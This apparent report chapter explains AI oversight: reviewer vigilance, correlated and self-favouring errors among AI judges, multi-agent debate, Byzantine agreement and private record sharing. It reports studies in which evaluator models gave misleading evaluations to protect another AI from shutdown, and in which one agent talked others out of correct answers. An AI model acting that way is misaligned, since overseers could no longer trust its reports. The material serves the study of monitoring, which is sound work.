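Rare problems are easier to miss as well. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. A reliable agent creates the same difficulty for its supervisor, because most of what the supervisor checks is fine. The agent is still safer overall if its mistakes become rarer faster than people get worse at catching them.

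These were laboratory tasks, and none involved an agent's trace. The exact percentages won't apply to a person approving commands or warehouse picks, but there is little reason to think such a person would be immune.

### Four possible remedies

Sorting requests by risk gives reviewers fewer decisions and more time for each. Suppose 20 of 1,000 daily requests are harmful, and a filter selects 100 for review, including 18 of the harmful ones. Reviewers then have ten times as long for each request, and 18% of the requests they see are harmful instead of 2%, which should also help them stay alert. But the other two harmful requests go through without review.

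Anthropic measured a filter of this kind, an AI model that decides which of Claude Code's actions may go ahead without the user's approval. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Such a filter may be better than a user who approves everything, but it is worse than a careful one. Waymo reserves collisions and other complex cases for its most experienced assistants, and after the power cut it introduced a system for prioritising problems. It has not published results for either measure.

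A company can also limit the workload by scheduling breaks. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept their performance up. The robotaxi companies' break policies vary widely. According to the letters to Markey, May Mobility's assistants get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. None of the companies reported how its schedule affects mistakes.

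Breaks don't help much if demand suddenly multiplies. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. To plan for a surge, a company could calculate how many cars its existing staff can support. With 70 assistants, requests that take 40 seconds each and a rule that staff should be busy at most 70% of the time, it could run 735 cars that each ask for help every ten minutes. Few companies would accept such a small fleet to prepare for a rare emergency, so they also need cars that can park safely without help.

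Companies can plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether they caught the weapon. A company could slip harmful requests into an approval queue in the same way, as long as its software never carries them out. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted requests, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot, and planted errors in agents' traces have often been easier to spot.

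Planting errors may improve attention as well as measure it. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. This has the best experimental support of the four remedies besides rest breaks, though the evidence comes from people searching images, not reviewing agents.

The evidence is weakest for tools that summarise traces. They save reading time, and some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already ask agents to summarise or diagram their own work. But a summary can leave out a mistake or make it look reasonable. In experiments Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A useful test of a summary tool would be to give two groups of reviewers the same traces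 containing errors, let only one group use the tool, and compare the errors each group catches and the time it takes.

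## Do several overseers catch more than one?

Adding checkers reduces the number of missed errors, but it helps less when the checkers' mistakes share a cause. Suppose three checkers in the warehouse each miss 10% of wrong boxes, and any of them can stop a box. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of wrong boxes. But if 30% of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a smudged label, together they miss about 3%.

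### Failures with a common cause

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. Nuclear plants have several emergency generators so that they stay safe if one fails, but the 2011 tsunami disabled all but one of the diesel generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

The simplest way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. Let *q* be the share of faults that each checker misses, and β the share of those misses that have a common cause. The chance that all *n* checkers miss a fault is then about

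β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

Each extra checker shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged:

| Arrangement | Wrong boxes that all checkers miss |
|---|---|
| Three checkers, each missing 10%, β = 30% | 3.03% |
| Ten checkers, each missing 10%, β = 30% | 3.00% |
| Three checkers, each missing 5%, β = 30% | 1.50% |
| Three checkers, each missing 10%, β = 10% | 1.07% |

Adding seven more checkers barely helps here, while using better checkers or reducing shared causes helps a lot. The model is crude because it assumes that a cause affects either one checker or all of them.

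The number of checkers that must object also matters. If two of the three must agree before a box is stopped, even independent checkers let 2.8% of wrong boxes through. If one objection is enough, false alarms add up. Three independent checkers that each object to 2% of correct boxes would together stop 5.9% of them.

### How far language models share their errors

For two checkers, the overlap depends on their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors, ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

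P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults both miss 1% if ρ is zero, but 3.7% if ρ is 0.3.

Companies often try to lower this correlation by using models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by giving 15 open models the same true and false claims and training probes to read each model's verdict from its internal values. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family. The models' own error rates affected the results more than the modest drop in correlation did.

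Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share at least one error. The check misses models that always get the comparison backwards, since each model's answers are consistent.

Voting among many models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

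Estimates based on pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The margin of error is wide because there were only 17 such problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. Still, no vote among these models could score above 94.8% on that test.

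Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time, so a unanimous panel still made a mistake in about one case in eleven.

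These items were often ambiguous, and people disagreed about many of them, so the panel might be worth more votes on questions with clear answers. Other kinds of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, a cheaper alternative to language models for scoring text, tended to make the same mistakes as language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of answers from more than 350 models, suggests that the problem could get worse as models improve. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. But more accurate models also make fewer errors,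 so a pair of them may still miss less overall.

### AI judges and their own kind

A model acting as a judge can also favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models showed this bias, although they weren't shown which model had written each answer. Revealing the names made the bias slightly smaller.

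The preference extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Familiar wording may explain much of this, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. The judges also changed their choice of winner 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

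AI judges may also favour AI writing in general. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge rated them far below reviews written by a language model. If a pharmacy uses an AI monitor to score its agent's messages to customers, the scores could therefore be too high.

Agents can also be biased when they check their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same actions in different settings. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier step. In one test with unsafe code, this made approval five times more likely. The bias was much smaller or absent when another model or a person had produced the action. A separate monitor that reads the action in a fresh conversation is therefore a better check than asking an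 agent to review what it has just done, even if the same model runs both.

### Leniency between AI systems

An AI monitor may also notice a problem but not report it accurately. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models in a fictional company, where some of them had to evaluate another AI system that would be shut down if it scored low. Nobody asked the evaluators to protect it, but all eight models showed some form of protective behaviour, which included misleading evaluations. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers don't know why. Possible explanations include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

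A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the main finding with five models. When it replaced the AI system being evaluated with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the evaluators were about as lenient. A general reluctance to cause a dismissal or shutdown is therefore a more likely explanation than loyalty among AI systems.

The scenarios were artificial and don't show how often a monitor would shield an agent in ordinary business. Companies can reduce the risk anyway by not telling the monitor about the consequences of a bad score or its past dealings with the agent. They can also compare some of its scores with those of a person who has seen the same evidence.

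### When agents talk before they decide

When agents discuss a case instead of voting separately, one agent can point out another's mistake, but it can also talk the others out of a correct answer. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of three agents over three rounds of debate, with one agent instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The accuracy of the final majority vote fell by between 10% and almost 40%. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the group had lost one of its three honest votes. GPT-4o resisted best, but all the models in the study are now old.

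*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that a single adversary usually had a fairly small effect on a group of agents. But even a lone adversary lowered the deciding agent's accuracy on most tasks when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence.

Honest agents can also mislead one another. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of a model that debated with three that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Compared with a simple vote on the initial answers, debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point in two models, and the gain in the third was too small to be sure of. After twelve rounds,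 the three debating agents together were worth barely more than one independent vote, so an overseer would learn little more from their agreement than from a single answer. The three agents that worked alone were worth about two votes.

The models in this study were small, and other groups may behave differently. But Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, also found that debate can lower accuracy as models abandon correct answers, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. In one comparison in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that corrected their own answers alone scored 66.7%, while agents that debated scored 60.7%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that how much agents conform depends on which group the other speakers supposedly belong to.

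Reid and colleagues recommend blind voting, in which each agent answers before seeing the others' answers. They also recommend varying the order in which agents contribute and limiting how much of the earlier discussion each agent sees. These measures prevent agents from copying one another, but don't address errors that all the agents make from the start.

### Agreement among unreliable machines

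Sometimes no trusted party can count the votes. Suppose robots from several companies share a loading bay and have to agree whether a gate is clear. A faulty robot might tell one neighbour "clear" and another "blocked". In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement if up to *f* of them may behave arbitrarily. Engineers call such failures Byzantine faults because Lamport and his colleagues later described the problem as one of Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who have to agree on a plan by messenger.

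A group of three robots can't cope with one faulty member. Robot B might hear "clear" from A, while C reports that A said "blocked". B can't tell whether A told them different things or C is misreporting.

With a fourth robot, D, they can solve the problem:

1. A sends its message to B, C and D.
2. B, C and D tell one another what they received.
3. Each of them takes the majority of the three reports.

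If A is faulty, the other three see the same reports and reach the same decision. If A is sound and one of the others is faulty, two correct reports outvote the false one.

The proof assumes that messages arrive on time, that each robot knows who sent each message it receives, and that no robot can prove to another what A said. Digital signatures remove the last limitation, because B could show C the signed message from A. With signatures, a group can tolerate more faulty members as long as messages arrive on time.

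If there is no limit on delays, the group needs 3*f* + 1 members even with signatures. In a group of *n*, a robot can wait for only *n* − *f* replies, since *f* robots may never answer. The silent robots may just be slow, so up to *f* of the replies may come from faulty ones. The honest replies must outnumber these, which requires *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*. A trusted overseer who receives every vote directly needs only 2*f* + 1 voters, but companies that don't trust one another may have no such overseer.

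Agreement does not guarantee that the answer is true. If low sun blinds the same model of camera on all four robots, they can follow the procedure perfectly and agree that a blocked gate is clear. The limit *f* covers all faults, whatever their cause, so one shared defect can produce more faults than *f* allows.

False identities can also push the number of faulty members past the limit. A group of ten can tolerate three faulty members, but one owner may have registered four of the ten under different names. John Douceur of Microsoft Research called this a Sybil attack in 2002 and showed that it is practically always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. On a network like Moltbook, where one person can run many agents, a vote among accounts would be a poor measure of how many people agreed. Cryptocurrencies limit such attacks by tying influence to computing power or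 money, which a person can't multiply just by inventing names.

### Robot swarms with a shared ledger

Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo applied a similar idea to robots in 2023. They tested it with up to 24 small physical robots and with larger swarms in simulation. The robots drove around a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white ones, while some faulty robots reported wrong values. Each robot kept a copy of a shared ledger, and a program on the ledger worked roughly as follows:

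1. A robot paid a deposit in digital tokens to submit its estimate.
2. The program compared the estimates from several robots.
3. Robots whose estimates were close to the group's got their deposits back and shared the deposits of the outliers.
4. A robot without enough tokens could no longer submit estimates.

Faulty robots gradually ran out of tokens and lost their influence, without any central computer to exclude them. The scheme also made false identities less attractive, because a new identity would have been useless without tokens.

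But the program could not check the floor, so it judged accuracy by agreement with the group. If most of the robots had the same badly calibrated sensor, the accurate robots would be outliers and lose their tokens. Later work has tried to depend less on the majority. In 2024 Moroncelli and colleagues simulated robots that build a map together, and used a ledger to test whether the robots' reports of their relative positions were geometrically consistent. This can expose a false report however many robots support it, because the distances and angles have to add up.

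### Who pays the overseer

Human overseers can also fail for the same reason, such as dependence on the organisation they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. One group of factories kept the normal system. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated.

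Auditors under the normal system reported many factories as just below the legal limit when their real emissions were higher. Those under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

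Hiring a second auditor under the old rules would probably have achieved much less, because both would have wanted the factory's business. Anthropic addresses part of this problem by barring its outside evaluators from depending on it financially, but the company still chooses the evaluators.

### Duties that fall between overseers

Several overseers may each assume that another is responsible. When the British bank Northern Rock ran short of money in 2007, the Financial Services Authority supervised individual banks, the Bank of England watched the stability of the whole system, and the Treasury was responsible for the overall framework. A parliamentary committee later criticised the lack of clear leadership among the three. In the wrong-medicine example, the warehouse might skip checking a tablet's strength because the pharmacy receives a photo of every box, while the pharmacy uses the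 photo only to confirm that the box is undamaged.

Psychologists call the underlying effect diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard another participant apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

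A similar effect can occur when people check a machine's work. In 2023 Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues asked 42 people to look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly checked already. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People who worked with the robot found 3.3 of them on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time searching, so the people with the robot may have looked less attentively. Warehouse staff who check boxes after an AI monitor could react the same way.

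In hospitals, a second check can become a formality. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check about 3,500 of these doses, but the second nurse worked independently for only about 1% of them. Usually, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a dose calculation. These checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. Because independent checks were so rare, the study provides little evidence about how well they would work.

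### What an extra overseer adds

A company can measure what another checker would contribute before it pays for one. Suppose that it plants 1,000 wrong boxes and its present AI monitor misses 100 of them. It then gives the same boxes to two candidates:

| Candidate | Wrong boxes it misses | Wrong boxes that both it and the present monitor miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 80 | 60 |
| Barcode scanner | 200 | 20 |

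Although the language model is the better checker on its own, adding the scanner helps more because it relies on different evidence and catches 80 of the 100 boxes that the monitor misses. An independent second model would have missed only eight of those boxes. Ability still matters, because even an independent checker is no help if it catches nothing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites earlier work to make the same point about AI reviewers of research papers. A different model can find errors that a reviewer of the same model misses, but its ability matters as much as its independence.

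The scanner would lose most of its advantage if it read labels that the warehouse had printed from a faulty database, since the monitor might compare the box with the same database. The scanner should instead read the manufacturer's code and compare it with the pharmacy's signed order. A person who reviews difficult cases should likewise see the order and the photo, and record a judgement, before seeing the monitor's verdict. The companies also have to agree who checks the strength of the tablets and who can hold the parcel.

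## Can records be shared without exposing people and trade secrets?

Every additional checker needs access to some information. If a scanner in the warehouse compares each box with the pharmacy's signed order, the warehouse company learns what the pharmacy sells and, unless someone hides the customers' names, who takes blood-pressure tablets. The records used to trace failures also describe customers, bystanders and how a company works. The more parties can read these records, the more likely it is that one will misuse or lose them.

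### What an agent's records give away

An agent's instructions can reveal much more about a person than a list of visited websites can. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Nobody who helps with the booking needs all of this information. If the agent also uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a job site, anyone who obtains records from all of them can build a profile of the person, even if the identifier names only the software.

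Shared records can also reveal information about companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the audit context attached to each request in their design shows outsiders roughly how large a task is, who worked on it earlier and how the work was divided. Receipts from an outside log also include a position in that log. If the pharmacy had a log to itself, a competitor could order something on Monday and again on Tuesday, find positions 41,200 and 43,700 on the receipts, and conclude that the pharmacy had registered about 2,500 records in between. A log shared by many companies would hide how many records came from the pharmacy.

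Sharing business records with rivals can also hurt customers. After Chile made petrol stations publish their prices online in 2012, average margins rose by roughly a tenth, according to a 2019 study by Fernando Luco. Economists discovered the higher margins in Germany by using its public price feed, but the feed may also have helped the pricing programs follow one another's prices.

### Cameras in streets and homes

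In July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, took two 15-year-olds from a Waymo car. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that the teenagers had allegedly been drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from the car. According to the police, Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and called the police.

Four months later, Waymo faced the opposite complaint. Police records showed that most hit-and-runs involving its cars around Phoenix went unsolved and that officers repeatedly asked for video they never received, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before releasing footage, for privacy reasons. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it also reviews the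 scope of each request, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026).

These positions are compatible, since a company can report a danger it notices and still insist on a warrant before it hands over video. But the people in the video have little say in either case. Since 2015, US law has treated the data in a car's crash recorder as the property of the car's owner or lessee. That protects private drivers, but a robotaxi usually belongs to its operator, so the law doesn't protect its passengers or passers-by.

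Staff and contractors may see the footage as well. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers hired to label images from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had posted some of them in private online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the robots' users had agreed to send it data, but they presumably had not agreed to have the images shared with strangers.

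Some household robots are designed to rely on remote staff. 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot Neo in October 2025, and 1X employees can steer Neo through chores it hasn't learned. The owner must approve this, and can have people blurred in the video or put rooms off limits.

### What one humanoid robot sent to its maker

Owners may not know what their robot transmits. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, and intercepted its messages just before it encrypted them. Every five minutes, the robot sent its battery readings, tilt, motor positions, running programs and memory use to servers in China. He found no request for consent and no way to opt out, and the robot restarted the reporting programs if somebody stopped them.

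The study's abstract adds audio, visual and spatial data to this list, but the evidence for that is weaker. Mayoral-Vilches found that the microphones recorded continuously, and that camera and mapping data circulated inside the robot along with software that could send video to the cloud. The intercepted report that he prints contains none of this. In ten minutes, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, an average of

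187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

Even poor live video usually needs at least a hundred times as much data. The study also gives a transmission rate of about 1 megabit per second, but ten minutes at that rate would have produced some 77 megabytes, so the figure can only describe short bursts. The robot was therefore almost certainly not streaming video to that server during the test, although it may have been able to.

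According to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, Unitree says it doesn't collect private or sensitive data without authorisation, and no independent audit of the whole robot has settled the dispute. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, reports in *Insecure Humanoids* that the regular transmissions continued after Unitree's updates.

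The evidence is clearer for Unitree's older Go1 robot dogs, which came with an apparent backdoor that let anyone spy on customers, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Critics in China, meanwhile, fear that a robot Unitree developed with the American chipmaker Nvidia could leak data to the United States, according to OECD's *NVIDIA-Unitree Humanoid Robot Collaboration Sparks National Security Concerns in China* (2026).

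*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, points out that even motor readings can reveal routines and a building's layout when collected over a long period. It recommends putting the robot on a separate network that blocks all but approved connections. Keeping the robot offline is safer, but it then loses updates and some functions. Rewriting its software voids the warranty.

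### Keeping the record at home

A company can avoid much of this exposure by keeping its records private until somebody has a good reason to see them. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let it register only a hash, a short number computed from a record, in an outside log. If a dispute arises, the company hands over the record, and the investigator checks that it produces the same hash.

Someone who can read the log could guess a short record by hashing "one box, 5 mg" and every other product in the pharmacy's catalogue, then looking for a match. The pharmacy therefore has to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Even then, the log shows when something happened. If the company destroys the text, the hash proves only that a record existed.

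The pharmacy could also deposit an encrypted copy elsewhere and split the key, with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The software draws a random straight line

*y* = *s* + *ax*

where *s* is the key. The pharmacy, a regulator and an independent adjudicator each receive one point on the line. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find *s*, while one point alone is compatible with every possible key. The pharmacy then can't block an inquiry that the other two support, and the regulator can't browse alone. But two of the three could also conspire to open records without cause.

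### Names that change

An agent can use a different identifier with each company, so that a pharmacy and a bank, for example, can't link its activities by matching identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this for cases where nobody needs to combine the records. If an auditor needs to, they suggest encrypting a common identifier so that only that auditor can read it. Before a request leaves its systems, a company could also replace the list of agents that have already handled it with a meaningless code, and keep the key.

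Changing names makes it harder to exclude an abusive agent, which can return under a new one. It may not hide the customer either. Suppose a million people in a city use shopping agents. One in 500 lives in a particular postcode, one in 50 takes a particular medicine, and one in ten orders at night. If these facts are independent, the number of people who fit all three is only

1,000,000 / (500 × 50 × 10) = 4

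### Proving the order without the diagnosis

Instead of hiding a whole record, a company can disclose selected parts of it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that an agent reveal a chosen subset of its attributes for an audit or when it delegates a contract. A prescription could work the same way. Suppose the pharmacy has to prove to the warehouse company that a doctor authorised the tablets:

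1. The doctor's software lists the patient's name, the diagnosis, the medicine, the strength, the quantity and the expiry date.
2. It adds a different random number to each item, hashes each one, and signs the list of hashes.
3. The pharmacy receives the items, the random numbers and the signed list.
4. It sends the warehouse the signed list, along with the last four items and their random numbers.
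5. The warehouse hashes these four items, finds the results in the list, and checks the doctor's signature.

Hashes hide the name and the diagnosis. The warehouse has to know the medicine to pick it, and a blood-pressure medicine largely reveals the diagnosis, so the patient's main protection is that the warehouse doesn't learn whose medicine it is. The delivery firm needs the address but not the medicine.

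If the pharmacy shows the same signed list for every refill, the warehouse can tell that the orders belong to one patient. The doctor's software could prevent this by issuing a new list each time. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, describes zero-knowledge proofs as another way to prevent it. The survey adds that none of these methods can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine.

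### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One of the simplest, which Claus Schnorr published in 1989, lets an agent prove that it holds the private key *x* that matches a public key *y* = *g*ˣ. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by very large numbers, so nobody can practically compute *x* from *y*.

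1. The agent picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*ʳ.
2. The auditor replies with a random number *c*.
3. The agent sends *s* = *r* + *cx*.
4. The auditor checks that *g*ˢ = *t* · *y*ᶜ.

An impostor could pass only by guessing *c* in advance, and the auditor can't work out *x* because *r* masks it. With more general methods, the pharmacy could prove that a hidden picking order and a hidden prescription are for the same medicine. It could then show an auditor that all its orders matched valid prescriptions without revealing any patient or product.

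Proofs about a large model's computation take much more computing time than proofs about a few numbers. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, when the run itself normally takes seconds. Newer methods are faster, but an agent may call a much larger model hundreds of times during one task. Such a proof can show, without revealing the approved model's parameters, that the model produced an output, but not that the output was sensible.

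### Running the auditor's program on hidden data

Secure hardware is a faster option. Some processors can isolate a program and encrypt its memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The auditor and the pharmacy first agree on a program, such as one that counts orders without a valid prescription. Once attestation confirms that the chip has loaded this program, the pharmacy releases its encrypted records, and the program outputs only the count.

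This approach requires trust in the chip. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. A company under audit would have that access if the machine were in its own building, so a neutral host would be safer.

The answers can also leak information. An auditor might ask how many customers ordered a certain medicine, then ask again with one customer left out. If the count falls by one, the auditor knows that customer ordered it. Chan and colleagues suggest protecting summary statistics with differential privacy, which adds small random errors to hide any one person's contribution. This works best for large groups, because the errors can be larger than a count of three or four.

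### Thirteen banks and ten million artificial payments

Banks have a similar problem, because a fraud may involve several of them and none can freely show its customers' payments to the others. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested two solutions with 13 institutions. In one test, banks checked information about suspicious accounts across borders. In the other, they trained a shared model to detect fraud. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, describe the planned design of the second test:

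1. Swift sends each bank a copy of its model for spotting unusual payments.
2. Each bank trains its copy on its own payments, including known frauds.
3. The bank returns the changes to the model but not the payments.
4. A server in secure hardware combines the changes, and every bank receives the improved model.

Changes to a model can reveal something about the data behind them, so the plan included secure aggregation, which shows the server only a combined result. Suppose banks A, B and C want to add the numbers 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one bank adds and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C, the banks send:

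| Bank | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 10 + 3 | 17 |
| B | 7 − 10 + 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 − 3 − 5 | −7 |

The secrets cancel out, and the server gets the correct total of 12 without learning any bank's own number.

The banks used ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift's announcement includes no false alarm rate, and "twice" could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Artificial data also contains only the kinds of fraud that somebody thought to include. Swift planned a second phase with real payments.

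Companies that run agents could use the same method to learn to recognise scams that each of them rarely sees. It would not help trace the wrong tablets, because it combines general lessons rather than the records of a single order. The account checks are closer to what an investigator needs.

Companies also need to know that sharing is legal. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial-crime office explained in June 2026 what banks may share to stop scams. A banking lobby group welcomed this but wants Congress to write the protection for sharing into law.

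### Who may open which record

Chan and colleagues would control both the detail of the records and the number that someone can see. A party might get totals, records without names, or named records. It might get all of them, only the results of approved searches, or particular records for which it has shown a compelling need. Each party should get the minimum it needs. For the medicine order, the rules might look like this:

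| Who asks | What they could see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Records about their own order | A request |
| Pharmacy or warehouse company | Both sides' records of the disputed handover | A complaint about that order |
| Researcher | Totals, such as wrong boxes per month | Approval of the search |
| Safety investigator | Named records of the orders concerned | An independent adjudicator's consent |
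| Police | Video from one place and time | A warrant |

Some limited sharing of records already exists. People in the EU can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and it normally has to answer within a month. This right doesn't cover the whole log. When the stakes are higher, a regulator may routinely get names. Chan and colleagues cite the US futures regulator, which collects identifying details of traders above a certain size so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers.

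Retention rules involve a similar compromise, because keeping records longer helps with late complaints but also gives thieves more time to steal them. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its "no-logging" option for some cloud customers. The warehouse could delete camera images after a few weeks unless a complaint requires them, but keep the much smaller handover records for years.

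US aviation law requires long recordings but restricts their release. In 2024 Congress extended the required cockpit voice recording on large airliners from two hours to 25 and gave airlines time to refit older aircraft. The NTSB may not publish the audio, only a transcript of the relevant parts.

The people with access need supervision too. The Associated Press reported in 2016 that US police officers had been fired, been suspended or resigned more than 325 times over three years for misusing confidential databases. Some had looked up former partners or neighbours. An append-only log of every search would let an adjudicator find such cases, if someone outside the searcher's organisation reads it. Kühlewind and Birkholz also avoid relying on a single verifier or outside log, and would compare several where the risk justifies it.

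### How wide the access should be

Supporters of wide access can point out that outsiders often find what operators miss or leave out. A school district's cameras recorded Waymo's violations in Austin, and economists found the higher petrol margins in Germany. A rule that opens records only after a complaint would not have revealed those margins, because no driver would have known to complain.

The argument against sharing records is based on how few companies run most agents and the computers they use. Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring the customers of the dominant computing providers would mean monitoring much of society, and that governments or the companies could abuse this power. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, people might also have to use an agent that logs too much or works badly in their language.

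Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and with free, open-source identifiers, so that people who run their own agents can get them. They would prioritize high-risk activities, and businesses over private users. In a shorter account, Chan adds that it may be enough to record that an agent used a tool, without recording the inputs and outputs.

Much of the case for wide access concerns companies' conduct, which outsiders can often study without knowing anyone's name. The German economists needed the stations' prices but not the drivers' identities, and a regulator can count wrong boxes without knowing who received them. Sharing such data widely reveals little about customers, though it may still help rivals. The conflict between access and privacy is much harder to avoid with street video. An operator can blur faces and number plates before sharing the footage, but police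 investigating a hit-and-run need the number plate.
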